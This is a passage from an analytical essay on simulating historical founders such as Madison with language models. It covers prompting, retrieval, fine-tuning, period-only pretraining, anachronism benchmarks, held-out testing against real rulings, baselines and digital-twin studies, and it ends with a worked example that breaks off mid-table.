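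Retrieval can return passages that are only loosely relevant, and it can also fail because words change meaning. In Madison's day "broadcast" described a way of sowing seed by hand, so a search of his papers for his views on broadcasting might return farming advice. Citations protect a reader from invented quotations, but the model still supplies the reasoning that leads from the quotations to the ruling.

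A written profile is meant to supply some of that reasoning. The builder proposes a tendency from the entries, such as "refuses a power he would like to have if the text does not grant it", and lists the entries for and against it. The tendencies that hold up go in the prompt. The Foundry Project's character document for Madison is a profile, and researchers have tried profiles of Supreme Court justices, which can be checked against their later rulings. Breen and Mackenzie Cooley did something narrower for the seventeenth-century writer Sir Thomas Browne, extracting the concepts that preoccupied him and the ways he reasoned about them. Breen used the list to drive a simulated conversation instead of just telling the model to be Browne.

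Critics can read a profile and object to a particular line, but a profile also attributes one historian's interpretation to the founder. If it described Madison simply as a strict reader of federal powers, the model would correctly predict his veto of the roads bill but not his 1816 approval of the bank. Adding "but defers to long practice" would fix the bank prediction, and the historian would then have to specify how long a practice must last.

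### Fine-tuning and the Lu Xun model

Fine-tuning a model on the founder's record can be cheap. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, fine-tuned a commercial OpenAI model on about 200 passages from 1905 to 1914 for $29.50. To do the same for a founder, the builder pairs questions with authentic passages that answer them, sets some of the pairs aside for testing, and pays the model's provider to run the training. Researchers fine-tuned an older model on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writings in much the same way.

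In *Beyond Profile*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed a more elaborate method for modeling the Chinese essayist Lu Xun. They started with Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, and trained it to predict the next token in 638 of his essays. They also trained it on third-person versions of the essays, in which "Comparison is the best thing" became a report that Lu Xun discusses the importance of comparison. This was meant to help the model separate the opinions Lu Xun held from those he was only describing, which is difficult with essayists. A Madison model would have the same difficulty with the objections he set out in order to answer.

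Then came three sets of exercises, which GPT-4o wrote from the essays. There were 1,914 multiple-choice questions about Lu Xun's views, 1,914 open questions with answers, and 1,907 of his sentences in a neutral rewording, which the model had to turn back into his style. Rather than change every parameter, Wang and colleagues adapted a standard shortcut called LoRA. It freezes each large table of parameters W₀ and trains two thin tables, B and A, alongside it, so that an input x produces

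W₀x + BAx.

If W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers. At the researchers' width of 64, B and A together hold about half a million. Their version has a separate B for each type of exercise but shares one A across all of them, to capture what is constant about Lu Xun.

The finished model, CharacterBot, got 88% of the multiple-choice questions right, against 73% for GPT-4o and 79% for Qwen without the extra training. On a question about why literature in China had not changed much, GPT-4o chose the influence of the old school, while CharacterBot chose Lu Xun's actual answer, that there had been no real revolution or progress behind it. When the models rewrote sentences in his style, another AI model scored CharacterBot 0.94 out of 1 and no rival above 0.53. CharacterBot's advantage in content on the open questions was much smaller. The AI judge gave it and GPT-4o the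 same content score, 3.2 out of 5, and two human experts put CharacterBot slightly ahead, at 3.8 to 3.5.

These results don't show that CharacterBot can extend Lu Xun's views to new questions. The researchers required every question to stay within its essay and avoid extrapolation. They also split the questions at random, so the test questions concern essays already used in the first stage of training. The 88% score means the model can recall and understand his published opinions. A founder model needs that ability, but a patient reader with a good search engine could do the same. Lu Xun is also an easy subject because he stated his opinions in essays throughout his career. Wang and colleagues say that fiction reflects an author's beliefs less directly, and they leave long-term consistency of belief for later work.

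### Training only on old text

Fine-tuning does not erase what a model learned earlier. A builder can avoid this problem by training a new model only on text from before a cutoff date. Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* that such models follow the divisions between historical periods more closely than fine-tuned models do.

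A founder's papers don't contain enough text to train a language model from scratch. A common rule of thumb allows one parameter for every 20 tokens of training text, and Kocur calculates that a million words would therefore support a model of about 100,000 parameters. By the same arithmetic, the Foundry Project's 468,000 words of Madison would support fewer than 50,000. The smallest of Kocur's models has 47 million. In practice, a builder has to train a model on texts from the founder's period and then fine-tune it on the founder's papers. Breen suggests this for Athanasius Kircher, a seventeenth-century Jesuit scholar, though only to explore which ideas were available to Kircher.

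Small period models are cheap to train but not very good. Kocur trained his for about $104, and Underwood and colleagues estimate that GPT-1914, their model trained on books from 1880 to 1914, would have cost $1,440 on commercial machines. GPT-1914 reproduces the style of its period well, but its paragraphs are less coherent than a modern model's.

Talkie is a much larger attempt. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases. Anyone can download it under an open licence (Willison, 2026). Its developers also trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same design and amount of computation. Talkie did about as well as the twin on language and arithmetic. It did worse on knowledge, but removing questions that would make no sense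 in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

Old texts are hard to transcribe accurately and to separate from later material. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions, which contain many errors, learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple clean-up raised that to about 70%. Newer AI transcription software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts. Later material also gets through the filters, as it did for Luo and colleagues. An early version of Talkie could list Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal laws, and the released version can produce some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

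The model's builders must then teach it to hold a conversation, but there are no transcripts from 1930 of people talking to a machine. Levine and colleagues began with etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. To help Talkie follow instructions better, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate its answers and trained it towards the ones Claude preferred. They finished with synthetic conversations between Talkie and another Claude model. They admit that this influences its behaviour in anachronistic ways, and an earlier version wrote in listicles after the training.

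Luo and colleagues kept modern influence out more strictly. Their model, TypewriterLM, has a 1913 cutoff and was trained to converse using answers in which every content word comes from a passage of old text. In a test on events from before each model's cutoff, TypewriterLM gave both the right year and a correct account for 6% of events, compared with 34% for Talkie. Talkie is nearly twice the size, which probably explains part of the difference, but a founder model would not be much use if it couldn't accurately describe most of the founder's world.

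Ending a model's training text at a given year does not make the model answer as if it were that year. Breen asked 100 copies of Talkie what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. In some answers the president was Herbert Hoover, and in others James Buchanan. When he asked Talkie about itself, it overwhelmingly described itself as male, often lived in London and tended to have a profession such as physician or journalist, much like the people who published in English in the nineteenth century. He also thinks the etiquette manuals make its conversation more Victorian than 1920s. Thierry Poibeau argues in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* that such models represent the surviving archive, with its biases of literacy, genre and preservation, and do not simulate past minds or populations. A Madison built on a period model would therefore start out as an average of the people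 who got into print, and his own papers would have to supply what was particular to him.

Another problem with modeling a founder from the 1780s is that most of the available old text was written later. TypewriterLM's training text begins in 1700, but most of it comes from the nineteenth century. Ending the text in 1791 would therefore mean giving up most of it, so a capable model would need text from decades that Madison never saw.

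### Anachronism

Anachronism is knowledge, style or values from a later period appearing in an answer that is meant to come from an earlier one. Factual errors are the easiest to catch. In a book from 1910, Alsace belongs to Germany and beriberi may be a fungal disease, so an answer that blames beriberi on a vitamin deficiency is clearly anachronistic. Anachronistic style is harder to detect and can change the meaning. *Chronologic* compares an 1888 medical textbook, which calls the heartbeat the "real cause" of blood flow, with a modern model, which calls it the "primary driver". All those words existed in 1888, but "primary driver" leaves room for other causes and "real cause" does not. A court that relied on similar wording from a simulated founder could be relying on a modern idea.

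Underwood and colleagues tested prompting by giving GPT-4o passages from books published from 1905 to 1914 and telling it to continue them in the same style. A program they had trained to estimate when a text was published dated most of the continuations to the twenty-first century. Giving GPT-4o twenty sample passages worked slightly worse than giving it one. The program's estimated dates for GPT-1914's text almost matched those of the real books, and so did its dates for text from a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model.

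The fine-tuned model did not fool people so easily. The researchers picked 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently, wrote a question for each, and had several models answer. They first asked three experts whether each answer was plausible for 1914. The experts accepted 48% of GPT-4o-mini's answers, 64% of GPT-4o's and 80% of the fine-tuned model's, but they found the task very hard and often had to do research. One difficulty was the question "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?" So the researchers instead showed a new group of experts the three models' answers alongside the authentic passage, all unlabelled, and asked which was authentic. If nobody could tell them apart, each would get about a quarter of the votes. The authentic passage got 56% and the fine-tuned model's answers got 30%.

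That is a good result for $29.50, but it is worrying for a court. People with relevant expertise mistook a fine-tuned imitation for the authentic passage nearly a third of the time, even when they saw the two side by side. A judge who reads a founder model's answer has no authentic passage to compare it with.

The researchers tentatively concluded that reliable simulation might require training on period prose, which they called the only method guaranteed to avoid anachronism. Talkie's knowledge of the United Nations suggests that this guarantee holds only if the documents in the archive are dated correctly.

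Modern values are the hardest thing to keep out of the model. Luo and colleagues can measure the share of events after 1913 that their model describes correctly, which is under 1%, but they have no such measure for social attitudes from after 1913, because finding those means drawing out particular answers and judging each one. The problem is bigger with a commercial chatbot, because its developers have trained it to be polite and fair-minded by present standards. Kocur warns that his period models, by contrast, repeat antisemitic statements, as their sources did. Madison owned slaves, and a commercial model's simulation of him would probably sound much more decent than he was. Many institutions would prefer that version, but they should know that the AI company's training made him sound that way.

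### Chronologic

*Chronologic* shows that commercial models have improved a lot since 2025. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens built this set of 866 questions with four colleagues. The questions come from 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930, including diaries, letters, trial records, textbooks and novels. Each question comes with a description of who is supposed to be speaking. The model has to fill in a missing sentence, give a fact, make an inference or, in the hardest questions, write a passage that could have appeared in that setting. For example, it might have to explain the fate of the soul after death as a theosophical magazine would have in 1903.

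The researchers score models in two ways. When they have access to a model's probabilities, they compare the probability it assigns to the authentic answer with those it assigns to several wrong ones, which include modern imitations and real passages from the wrong decade or point of view. They summarise the results with a Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth, so lower is better. Talkie's base version, which has no conversational training, had the best score, 0.157. It also gave the authentic answer the highest probability in 40% of the fill-in questions, compared with 11% for Qwen 2.5 72B, a modern model several times its size.

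For the second method, the models write their own answers. On the simpler questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares the answer with the authentic one and passes it if it is at least as good. The 346 harder questions need partial credit. The researchers have Claude Sonnet 5 compare the authentic passages and the wrong answers in pairs, and then fit a strength θ to each so that the probability of answer i beating answer j is

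1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

Chess ratings work the same way. The model's answer then goes through the same comparisons and gets its own strength estimate, θ. A fitted curve converts the gap between that θ and the authentic passages' average θ into a score, on a scale where an average authentic passage gets 90 out of 100.

One question is what an American army engineer in 1861 would have said about whether rifled guns would replace large smooth-bore ones in coastal forts. GPT-4o's answer, that the two would coexist "until rifled technology matures further", scored 16. The engineer could not have been so sure of the outcome, and the judge had instructions to guard against answers that showed too much knowledge of the future.

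On free writing the order reverses:

| Model | Fill-in | Writing in context | Facts and inference | Resemblance to human prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, conversational version | 6 | 33 | 23 | 32 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 35 | 26 | 65 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 66 | 44 | 69 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on period books | 39 | 54 | 63 | 88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90 | 68 | 93 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4, told the wrong context | 84 | 54 | 86 | 27 |
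| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 93 | 71 | 96 | 24 |

Talkie leads on likelihood because that test only measures whether a model assigns higher probability to authentic period sentences than to fakes, and Talkie learned its probabilities from such sentences. Modern models often do worse than chance on this test because they assign higher probability to a modern paraphrase than to the original. Writing an answer also requires following complicated instructions, staying coherent and imitating a particular decade and speaker. Talkie is weak at following complicated instructions, and its training didn't teach it to tell its decades apart. The newest commercial models can also reason before they answer. When the researchers showed reasoning models their own failed answers next to authentic ones, the models picked the authentic one 71% to 84% of the time, so they may be able to catch more of their own mistakes.

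No model is fully persuasive yet. GPT-6 Astra usually comes within a few years of its target date, but the researchers find that recent models exaggerate the features of old prose that differ from present norms. Characters in novels say "thee" and "thou" when they shouldn't, and women become improbably pious. A founder model could easily make the same mistake and produce a Madison who balances factions in every sentence because he is famous for it. Still, scores on the writing questions rose from 26 to 71 in about two years, and the researchers now think the first plausible historical chatbots may come from models that reflect on their answers rather than from models with no knowledge of the present. Three of them had tentatively reached a quite different conclusion in 2025.

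The results for GPT-4.1 are a reason for caution about fine-tuning a model on a founder. Training it on 340 examples from period books made its prose far more convincing, but its fill-in score fell from 66 to 39. The researchers put little weight on their measure of human-like prose because fine-tuning improves it so easily, but a board watching a demonstration would be impressed by that improvement.

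The benchmark covers types of writer, not individuals, and leaves out famous authors because models may have memorised them. Founders are famous, so a model may score well on Madison's known opinions by reciting them. GPT-5.4 scored 68 on the writing questions with the right descriptions, and still scored 54 when the descriptions were shuffled so that it answered as the wrong kind of person. Much of what makes an answer acceptable comes from the question and the period rather than from who is supposed to be speaking.

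The table below lists the five methods and their most common failures. Builders can combine methods, for example by giving a strong commercial model a profile and a searchable record, but the combined system also has the failures of each part.

| Method | Later knowledge, style or values | When the record is silent | Other common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Modern values under period prose, and recent models overdo the style | Invents a fluent answer | Copies the popular image of the founder |
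| Retrieval | Quotations are authentic, but the reasoning that joins them is modern | Returns the nearest passage, however remote | Misreads words that have changed meaning |
| Written profile | Same as the model that reads it | Stretches a tendency to cases it may not fit | Presents the profile writer's interpretation as the founder's character |
| Fine-tuning on the record | Improves style more than knowledge or values | Invents an answer in a more convincing voice | Can weaken the model's other abilities |
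| Training only on old text | Least of the five, but misdated files and modern conversational training let some in | Falls back on the average published writer of the period | Knows little, follows instructions badly and drifts between decades |

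## Testing the model on rulings it has not seen

An institution can test a founder model against the founder's actual rulings. The tester removes some rulings from the record before anyone trains or prompts the model, describes each case as it stood before the founder ruled, and compares the model's answers with the real ones. If the founder is dead, this is the best check available, because the founder cannot review the model's work. But a model that gets 78% right may be excellent or useless, depending on how well a predictor with no particular knowledge of the founder would have done and how often the founder would have ruled the same way on the same case twice.

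### Keeping the answer out of the test

Deleting the veto message is not enough to test whether a Madison model can predict his veto of the roads and canals bill in March 1817. Madison's later letters may refer to the veto, biographers discuss it, and a written profile based on those biographies will reflect it. The simplest protection is to give both the model and whoever writes the profile only documents from before the ruling. The model can still use Madison's 1815 bank veto and his messages recommending roads, which is fair because a lawyer in 1817 could have read them too.

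The description of the case can also give the answer away. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) describes an example from the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases. When the court rejects an appeal, its judgments typically introduce the losing argument with "alors selon le moyen que", and when it overturns the lower court they use "alors que". Programs trained on these judgments have predicted the outcome with up to 98.6% accuracy, and Zambrano suspects that they learned to spot such cues instead of weighing the cases. Someone summarising the 1817 bill for a Madison model could likewise give the answer away by calling it an attempt to stretch the commerce power, because that was Madison's objection. Someone who has not read the ruling should write the summary from committee reports, petitions and newspapers that predate it.

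Related documents have to be either all in the training data or all in the test data. Zambrano's data consist of 18,937 custody rulings from 10,306 cases, since French courts can rule separately on each child. If one sister's ruling is in the training data and the other's is in the test data, a model can copy the first. Founders' papers also contain many related documents, for instance when a founder explains one decision to a legislature, a friend and a newspaper.

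The tester should also decide beforehand what counts as a right answer. Rulings are easy to compare, but a model can predict the right one for the wrong reason. For example, it might predict Madison's 1817 veto on the ground that he thought canals were a waste of money, when he had recommended them himself. That model would probably fail on the next bill. Historians can grade the reasons separately, without knowing which answers came from the model and which from the founder.

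### What a predictor could do without the founder

A baseline is the score of a simpler predictor that uses no information specific to the founder. Without one, a model can look good only because the test is easy. Presidents sign nearly every bill, so a program that always answered "sign" would predict almost any president's decisions very well. At the U.S. Supreme Court, Zambrano notes, always predicting a win for the side that appealed is right nearly 68% of the time, because the Court tends to take cases in which it sees a plausible reason to reverse. Five of the six computer models he lists for that court scored roughly 70% to 75%, only a few points above that baseline.

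A founder model needs a stronger baseline than that. The obvious choice is the same general model, given the same description of the case and told to answer as a well-informed official of the period, without the founder's name or papers. The difference between the two scores shows what the founder's record added. A second baseline, with the founder's name but still no papers, would show how much the general model had already learned about the founder.

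Zambrano's custody study found a real gain from using one person's record. French law gives appeal judges wide discretion over where a child lives after a separation. He had a language model, Llama 3.3, read each judgment and fill in a form with details such as what the parents had asked for, whether either had a history of abuse, and who lived near the school. He then trained simple statistical models on the forms, thirteen on the rulings of a single judge each and one on 11,975 rulings by many other judges. He tested each model on the 20% of its rulings that he had kept out of training.

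The best single-judge models reached an F1 score of 92.85%, against 82.63% for the general model, which had at least twenty times as many examples. F1 combines how often a model's predictions of an outcome are correct with the share of real instances of that outcome it finds. The single-judge models performed poorly on other judges' cases, so each had evidently learned something specific to its own judge.

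That is encouraging for founder models, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The 92.85% is the best result among thirteen judges, and each judge had about 300 to 800 rulings, so some tests had only about 60 cases. Llama also filled in the forms from finished judgments, in which the judge had already chosen which facts to mention. Zambrano restricted the forms to facts that people could have known beforehand, but he checked Llama's reading against a human expert's only for the outcomes. Some of the apparent patterns in how a judge decides cases may therefore be patterns in how the judge describes them.

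An institution could sensibly test its method on living judges before applying it to a dead founder, but France makes it a crime to use judges' names to analyse or predict their decisions, with penalties of up to five years in prison. Zambrano replaced the judges' names with seven-letter dictionary words, such as Anatole, Babiche and Cabeche.

### Founders the model already knows

A tester can remove a ruling from the record but not from the general model that the builder started with. A Madison model that "predicts" the 1817 veto may therefore be reproducing a textbook account. *Chronologic* leaves out famous authors because of this problem.

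*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces LePhilBench, a benchmark based on Supreme Court opinions. Its test set has 110 cases, each with one opinion for the Court and one dissent, so two justices gave opposite answers to the same yes-or-no question. The researchers built a profile of each justice from that justice's earlier opinions. A language model scored each earlier opinion on fourteen scales, such as whether it followed a law's text or its purpose, and whether it treated the Constitution's meaning as fixed or evolving. Each score was −1, +1 or, if the opinion gave no clear sign, 0. The researchers then averaged the non-zero scores.

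The model being tested received the facts, the question and one justice's profile, but not the justice's name or whether the justice had written for the Court or in dissent.

As a control, the researchers also ran the models with no profile. A model then gives the same answer for both justices in a case, so it is right about one and wrong about the other, and its average is always 50%. Those answers matched the Court's decision in 91% of cases, though always giving the more common answer would have matched it in only 57%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models mostly recalled what the Court had decided. That seems right, since the cases were already public when the companies released these models, and an online prediction league that Zambrano cites got only about 81% of Supreme Court cases right.

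| | Justice wrote for the Court | Justice dissented | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profile, ten models | 91% | 9% | 50% |
| With profile, ten models | 83% | 41% | 62% |
| With profile, best model (Gemini 3.7 Flash) | 89% | 53% | 71% |

The profiles raised accuracy by 31 points on the dissents and lowered it by only 8 on the Court's opinions. But even with a profile of a justice who went on to dissent, the average model gave the Court's answer about six times out of ten, which is worse than chance. The weakest models barely used the profile, and GPT-5.6 Luna averaged under 52%.

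A founder who ruled alone wrote no dissents, but most founders made some rulings that surprised well-informed people at the time, such as Madison's 1817 veto of a policy he had recommended. These rulings are the most important part of the test because people can predict the expected ones without a founder model. LePhilBench suggests that the surprising rulings are also the ones models get wrong. A tester should report the score on them separately, as Zheng and colleagues did with the dissents.

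LePhilBench also has lessons for writing profiles. Averaging a justice's tendency on each scale across the whole career gave a larger gain than using only the most recent tendency. Giving recent opinions more weight than old ones was very slightly better than a plain average. Even without the conservative-to-liberal scale, which is the closest to party politics, the other thirteen together improved accuracy by about 10 points.

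The cleanest way to reduce the memory problem is to test the model on rulings that never reached the internet. This works much better for a company or family trust with private records than for a nation. The tester can also change the names, dates and places in a famous case, though a good model may recognise it anyway. Zheng and colleagues withheld the justices' names and still list hidden recognition as a limitation. They propose further tests with unfamiliar cases and made-up profiles. A builder could, for example, give the model a false profile of Madison in which he trusted Congress with broad powers. If the model still vetoes the roads bill, the true profile probably did not cause the original veto.

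A model trained only on text from before the founder's rulings would avoid most of this, if its builders could make it capable enough.

### Answers that sound like the founder

The best-known experiment of this kind shows why asking people whether an answer sounds like the founder is a poor substitute for testing the model on held-back rulings, though it is much easier than assembling hundreds of them.

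Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles by Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher who wrote mostly about consciousness, free will and evolution. Dennett supplied the texts. They asked him ten questions, which he answered sincerely in a few sentences each, and then asked the model the same questions. They kept four of the model's answers to each question, without choosing the better ones. Then they showed 25 experts on Dennett the five answers to each question and asked which was his.

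The experts picked out Dennett's own answers from the model's 51% of the time. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time, and the researchers had predicted that the experts would score at least 80%. Readers of Eric Schwitzgebel's philosophy blog did about as well as the experts, at 48%, while members of the public, who only had to pick out the human philosopher, scored close to chance. Some of the experts' success came from the way Dennett referred to his fellow philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor. He called them "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model almost always used their surnames.

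On two questions, more experts picked one of the model's answers than picked Dennett's. One was whether anybody could build a robot that has beliefs. Dennett replied that today's smart machines don't have beliefs, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. Five experts chose that answer, while eleven chose one from the model saying that some existing robots probably have beliefs already, which sounded more like parts of his early work. Dennett later told the researchers he wished he had added a sentence, because he did think chess computers were agents of a very limited kind.

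The experts were comparing each answer with the published record, which on this question was a poor guide to what the man wrote that day. For the same reason, a founder model's answer can satisfy every scholar of the founder's papers even when the founder's own answer would have surprised them.

Other answers were wrong. One of the model's answers on whether animals suffer was that chimpanzees very probably can't, and that treating them humanely is like being kind to a stone. Experts rated that answer 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 meant "not at all like what Dennett might say". They gave the same rating to an answer about consciousness. Members of the public, who rated how much that answer resembled something a real philosopher might say, gave it 3.6. Schwitzgebel and colleagues warn that people who don't know an author's work may mistake the output of such a model for the author's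 views. Most members of a board or a court wouldn't know an eighteenth-century founder's work.

GPT-3 dates from 2020, and anyone repeating the experiment now would start from a much better model, though they could not repeat it with Dennett, who died in 2024. Newer studies have mostly produced better imitations without showing that the imitations reach the right decisions. In *JudgeMeNot*, Razumenko, Sturm and Grinberg (2026) fine-tuned models on the decisions of individual judges who write in Hebrew, and they report that the output is indistinguishable from real judges' reasoning. They measured how closely it matched in wording, style and meaning. Those measures are reasonable for a writing assistant, but a paragraph that grants an appeal and one that dismisses it can share nearly all their vocabulary, their style and most of their content.

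*Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) tested whether fine-tuning changes a model's opinions as well as its style. The researchers trained a small model on general text, then fine-tuned a copy on astronomy written by people who thought the sun went round the earth. The copy put the earth at the centre in 1.9% of its continuations, down from 3.3% before the fine-tuning. The researchers concluded that the training had mostly changed the style. The model was tiny and its output unstable, so a larger one might behave differently.

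The moot-court simulator described earlier, which predicts what a named Supreme Court justice will say next, had a similar problem. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* asked annotators which of two remarks was more realistic. Counting a tie as half a win, the justices' real remarks won 41% of their comparisons, while the best simulator won 56%. The researchers do not think their models outdid the justices. They had told the models to probe the lawyer's argument, whereas real justices also spend time on housekeeping.

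In one set of cases, the researchers rewrote the lawyer's last statement so that the lawyer gave up and began arguing for the other side. Any real justice would have remarked on this. The simulated justices did so less than 10% of the time, and most of the models hardly ever did. A lawyer who had read only transcripts of ordinary exchanges would have thought the simulation excellent. Testers can check a founder model in a similar way, for example by asking it a question that assumes the founder would approve of something he fought against for years.

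The simulators also asked a narrower range of questions than the justices do, and they mostly missed both jokes and the remarks that justices really meant for each other.

### Predicting one person instead of the average

Most of the evidence on whether language models can predict what a particular person will say comes from surveys. Researchers build a "digital twin" by giving a model a long record of someone's past answers and telling it to respond as that person. They then compare its answers to new questions with the person's own, which is possible because the subjects are alive.

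*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of this kind, run at Columbia University. The team gave each digital twin one person's answers to about 500 questions on demographics, personality, reasoning and money. They then asked the twins and their human counterparts new questions in 19 studies, on subjects such as privacy, politics and luxury goods, and measured 164 outcomes.

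The accuracy score measured how close the twin's answer was to the person's on the scale provided. If a person chose 7 on a scale from 0 to 10 and the twin chose 5, the accuracy was 80%. The twins averaged 75%, which is less impressive than it sounds because choosing answers at random scored 63%. When people from the same panel answered some earlier questions a second time, they matched their own first answers with about 82% accuracy. A model that received only fourteen facts about each person, such as age, income and party, did about as well as the full twin.

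The personal record did improve correlation, which measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that also did. A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The average was low, at about 0.2, but on one question about feeling a lack of control, the full record raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56, while accuracy rose only from 89% to 91%. Accuracy barely reflects how well a model tells one person from another, which is the purpose of a founder model.

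The studies have since appeared in *Science Advances*. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* reports that the researchers identified five distortions. The twins leaned on stereotypes, so a woman's twin tended to answer as an average woman. They were also more rational than the people they modeled and more optimistic about technology, and they were more accurate for educated and well-off people. A founder model with the same faults would be calmer and more logical than the founder was, and slightly too favorable toward technology such as video games.

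Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, worked out why a twin can have high accuracy and still know little about its human. They split the answer that person p gives to question i into parts:

answer = mᵢ + aₚ + bₚᵢ + noise

Here mᵢ is the average answer to the question, aₚ is how much higher or lower this person tends to answer in general, and bₚᵢ is how this person differs on this particular question. Noise is whatever changes when the same person answers again. Suppose people on average give a proposed road 60 points out of 100, and one woman gives it 35. Perhaps she rates most things 5 points lower than other people, dislikes this road by a further 15, and was in a bad mood that lowered her rating by another 5.

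Nobody can tell from a single answer how much of a person's difference from the average is stable and how much is noise. Ahn and colleagues could estimate this because one survey had asked about 2,000 people the same questions twice, roughly four weeks apart. They estimated that 61% of the difference was stable and the other 39% was noise that no model could predict. General tendencies accounted for 6 of the 61 points, and question-specific differences accounted for the other 55.

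The digital twins recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of it, so the information exists, but the models were not getting it from the records. Part of the shortfall came from the models themselves, because an ordinary statistical method trained on the same records plus other participants' answers to the question explained two to three times as much of people's differences from the average as the language models did.

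Ahn and colleagues also tried a simple baseline that predicts the average answer for everybody. It was more accurate than the language model in all four datasets they examined, by 1 to 3 points. This affects how to read the most quoted figure in the field. Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 people for two hours each and reported that their simulations matched the participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. Ahn and colleagues did not rerun that study, but they calculated a similar score for the Columbia group's first set of twins. The twins reached 89% of people's own consistency, and the average answer reached 93%. Of 52 studies that used such simulations, they found only six that compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions, and none of the six reported this baseline.

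Fine-tuning reduced the question-specific part that the model recovered, from 4.3 points to 1.7 in the data from the 19 Columbia studies and from 5.7 to 0.5 in the repeated survey. But in the Columbia data it made the spread of the model's answers look much more like that of human answers, so anyone who judged by the general look of the results would have preferred the fine-tuned model.

A third dataset shows how skipping the held-back test can mislead. One fine-tuned model explained 7.6% of people's differences from the average in the 170 studies used to train it, but only 0.7% in 40 new studies. That was less than the same researchers got from a small OpenAI model without that training.

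The twins recovered about a quarter of the question-specific part on ten questions about which policies people supported, but under 1% on 29 questions about other things. Their records included each person's party and political ideology, which fits the explanation that a record helps with questions close to what it covers. Ahn and colleagues can't tell whether the records lacked the information needed for the other questions or the model failed to use it. In the Columbia studies, however, the twins did worse on politics than on personality and social questions, so how close a question is to the record seems to matter more than its topic.

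### How far survey respondents stand in for a founder

A founder model may recover more or less than a tenth of what was distinctive about the founder, because a founder with a large archive differs from a survey respondent in ways that could make its predictions better or worse.

A founder's record is usually longer and more relevant than the data behind a Columbia twin. Each twin had about 128,000 characters to go on, or roughly 20,000 words, much of it from personality tests. The Foundry Project had more than twenty times as many words by Madison himself, most of them about government, the subject people want to ask him about. The founder also gave reasons. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) had people compare pairs of AI answers and explain their choices, then gave a model a few of one person's choices and asked it to predict others. Adding that person's explanations helped,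 and examples from a different person helped far less. A founder's considered ruling is also likely to be less noisy than a multiple-choice answer from someone paid per survey.

More text does not guarantee better predictions, however, since Peng and colleagues found that a summary a tenth as long as the full record did just as well on every measure. A model also gets some of a respondent's answers right by guessing what the average person would say. That guess is usually decent because most of the model's training text comes from the respondent's own society, but the model has far less text to draw on for a Virginia planter in 1791. Nobody asked 2,000 of Madison's neighbours the same questions, so a tester can't calculate the average answer and has to let a model estimate it. If the estimate is bad, the baseline will be too easy to beat, and the founder model will look better than it is.

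The custody judges are probably a closer match to a founder than the survey respondents, because they made real decisions of one type hundreds of times and left written reasons. A philanthropist who personally ruled on thirty years of grant applications is in a similar position, and I expect a model of that person to do much better than a tenth on another application. The drafter of a constitution usually leaves a less useful record. Madison left plenty of argument but few rulings, and each concerned a different problem. The survey results suggest that a model of him could do poorly, particularly on subjects his papers barely touch. Even a good score on familiar kinds of case may not carry over to new ones.

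### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A charitable trust has kept its late founder's decisions on grant applications, none of which appeared online. The tester holds back 200 of them and gives the rest to the builder. The baseline is a general model that receives each application, the date and a short description of what such trusts usually fund. It predicts 150 of the 200 correctly, or 75%. The founder model, which also has the founder's papers, predicts 156, or 78%.

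To find out how consistent the founder was, the tester looks for pairs of nearly identical applications that reached the founder several years apart. The founder gave both the same answer in 90% of the pairs. On that basis a very good model could expect to get about 180 of the 200 right, which is 30 more than the baseline. The founder model got 6 more:

(156 − 150) / (180 − 150) = 6 / 30 = 1/5

The model has therefore captured a fifth of the possible gain over the baseline. An advertiser could truthfully say that it was 87% as accurate as the founder's own consistency allows, since 156 is 87% of 180, without mentioning that the baseline had reached 83%.

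The 90% is only a rough ceiling. Suppose the founder had a settled view on every type of application but departed from it at random one time in twenty. Two rulings on the same question would then agree about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905), but a model that always gave the settled view would be right 95% of the time. The ceiling would be 190, and the founder model's share of the gain would fall to 15%. The 90% may also understate the founder's consistency, either because the pairs are less alike than they seem or because the founder deliberately changed their mind between rulings.

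The tester then has to ask whether the gain of 6 is real. Counting how the two models did on each application gives:

| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Founder model right | 140 | 16 |
| Founder model wrong | 10 | 34 |

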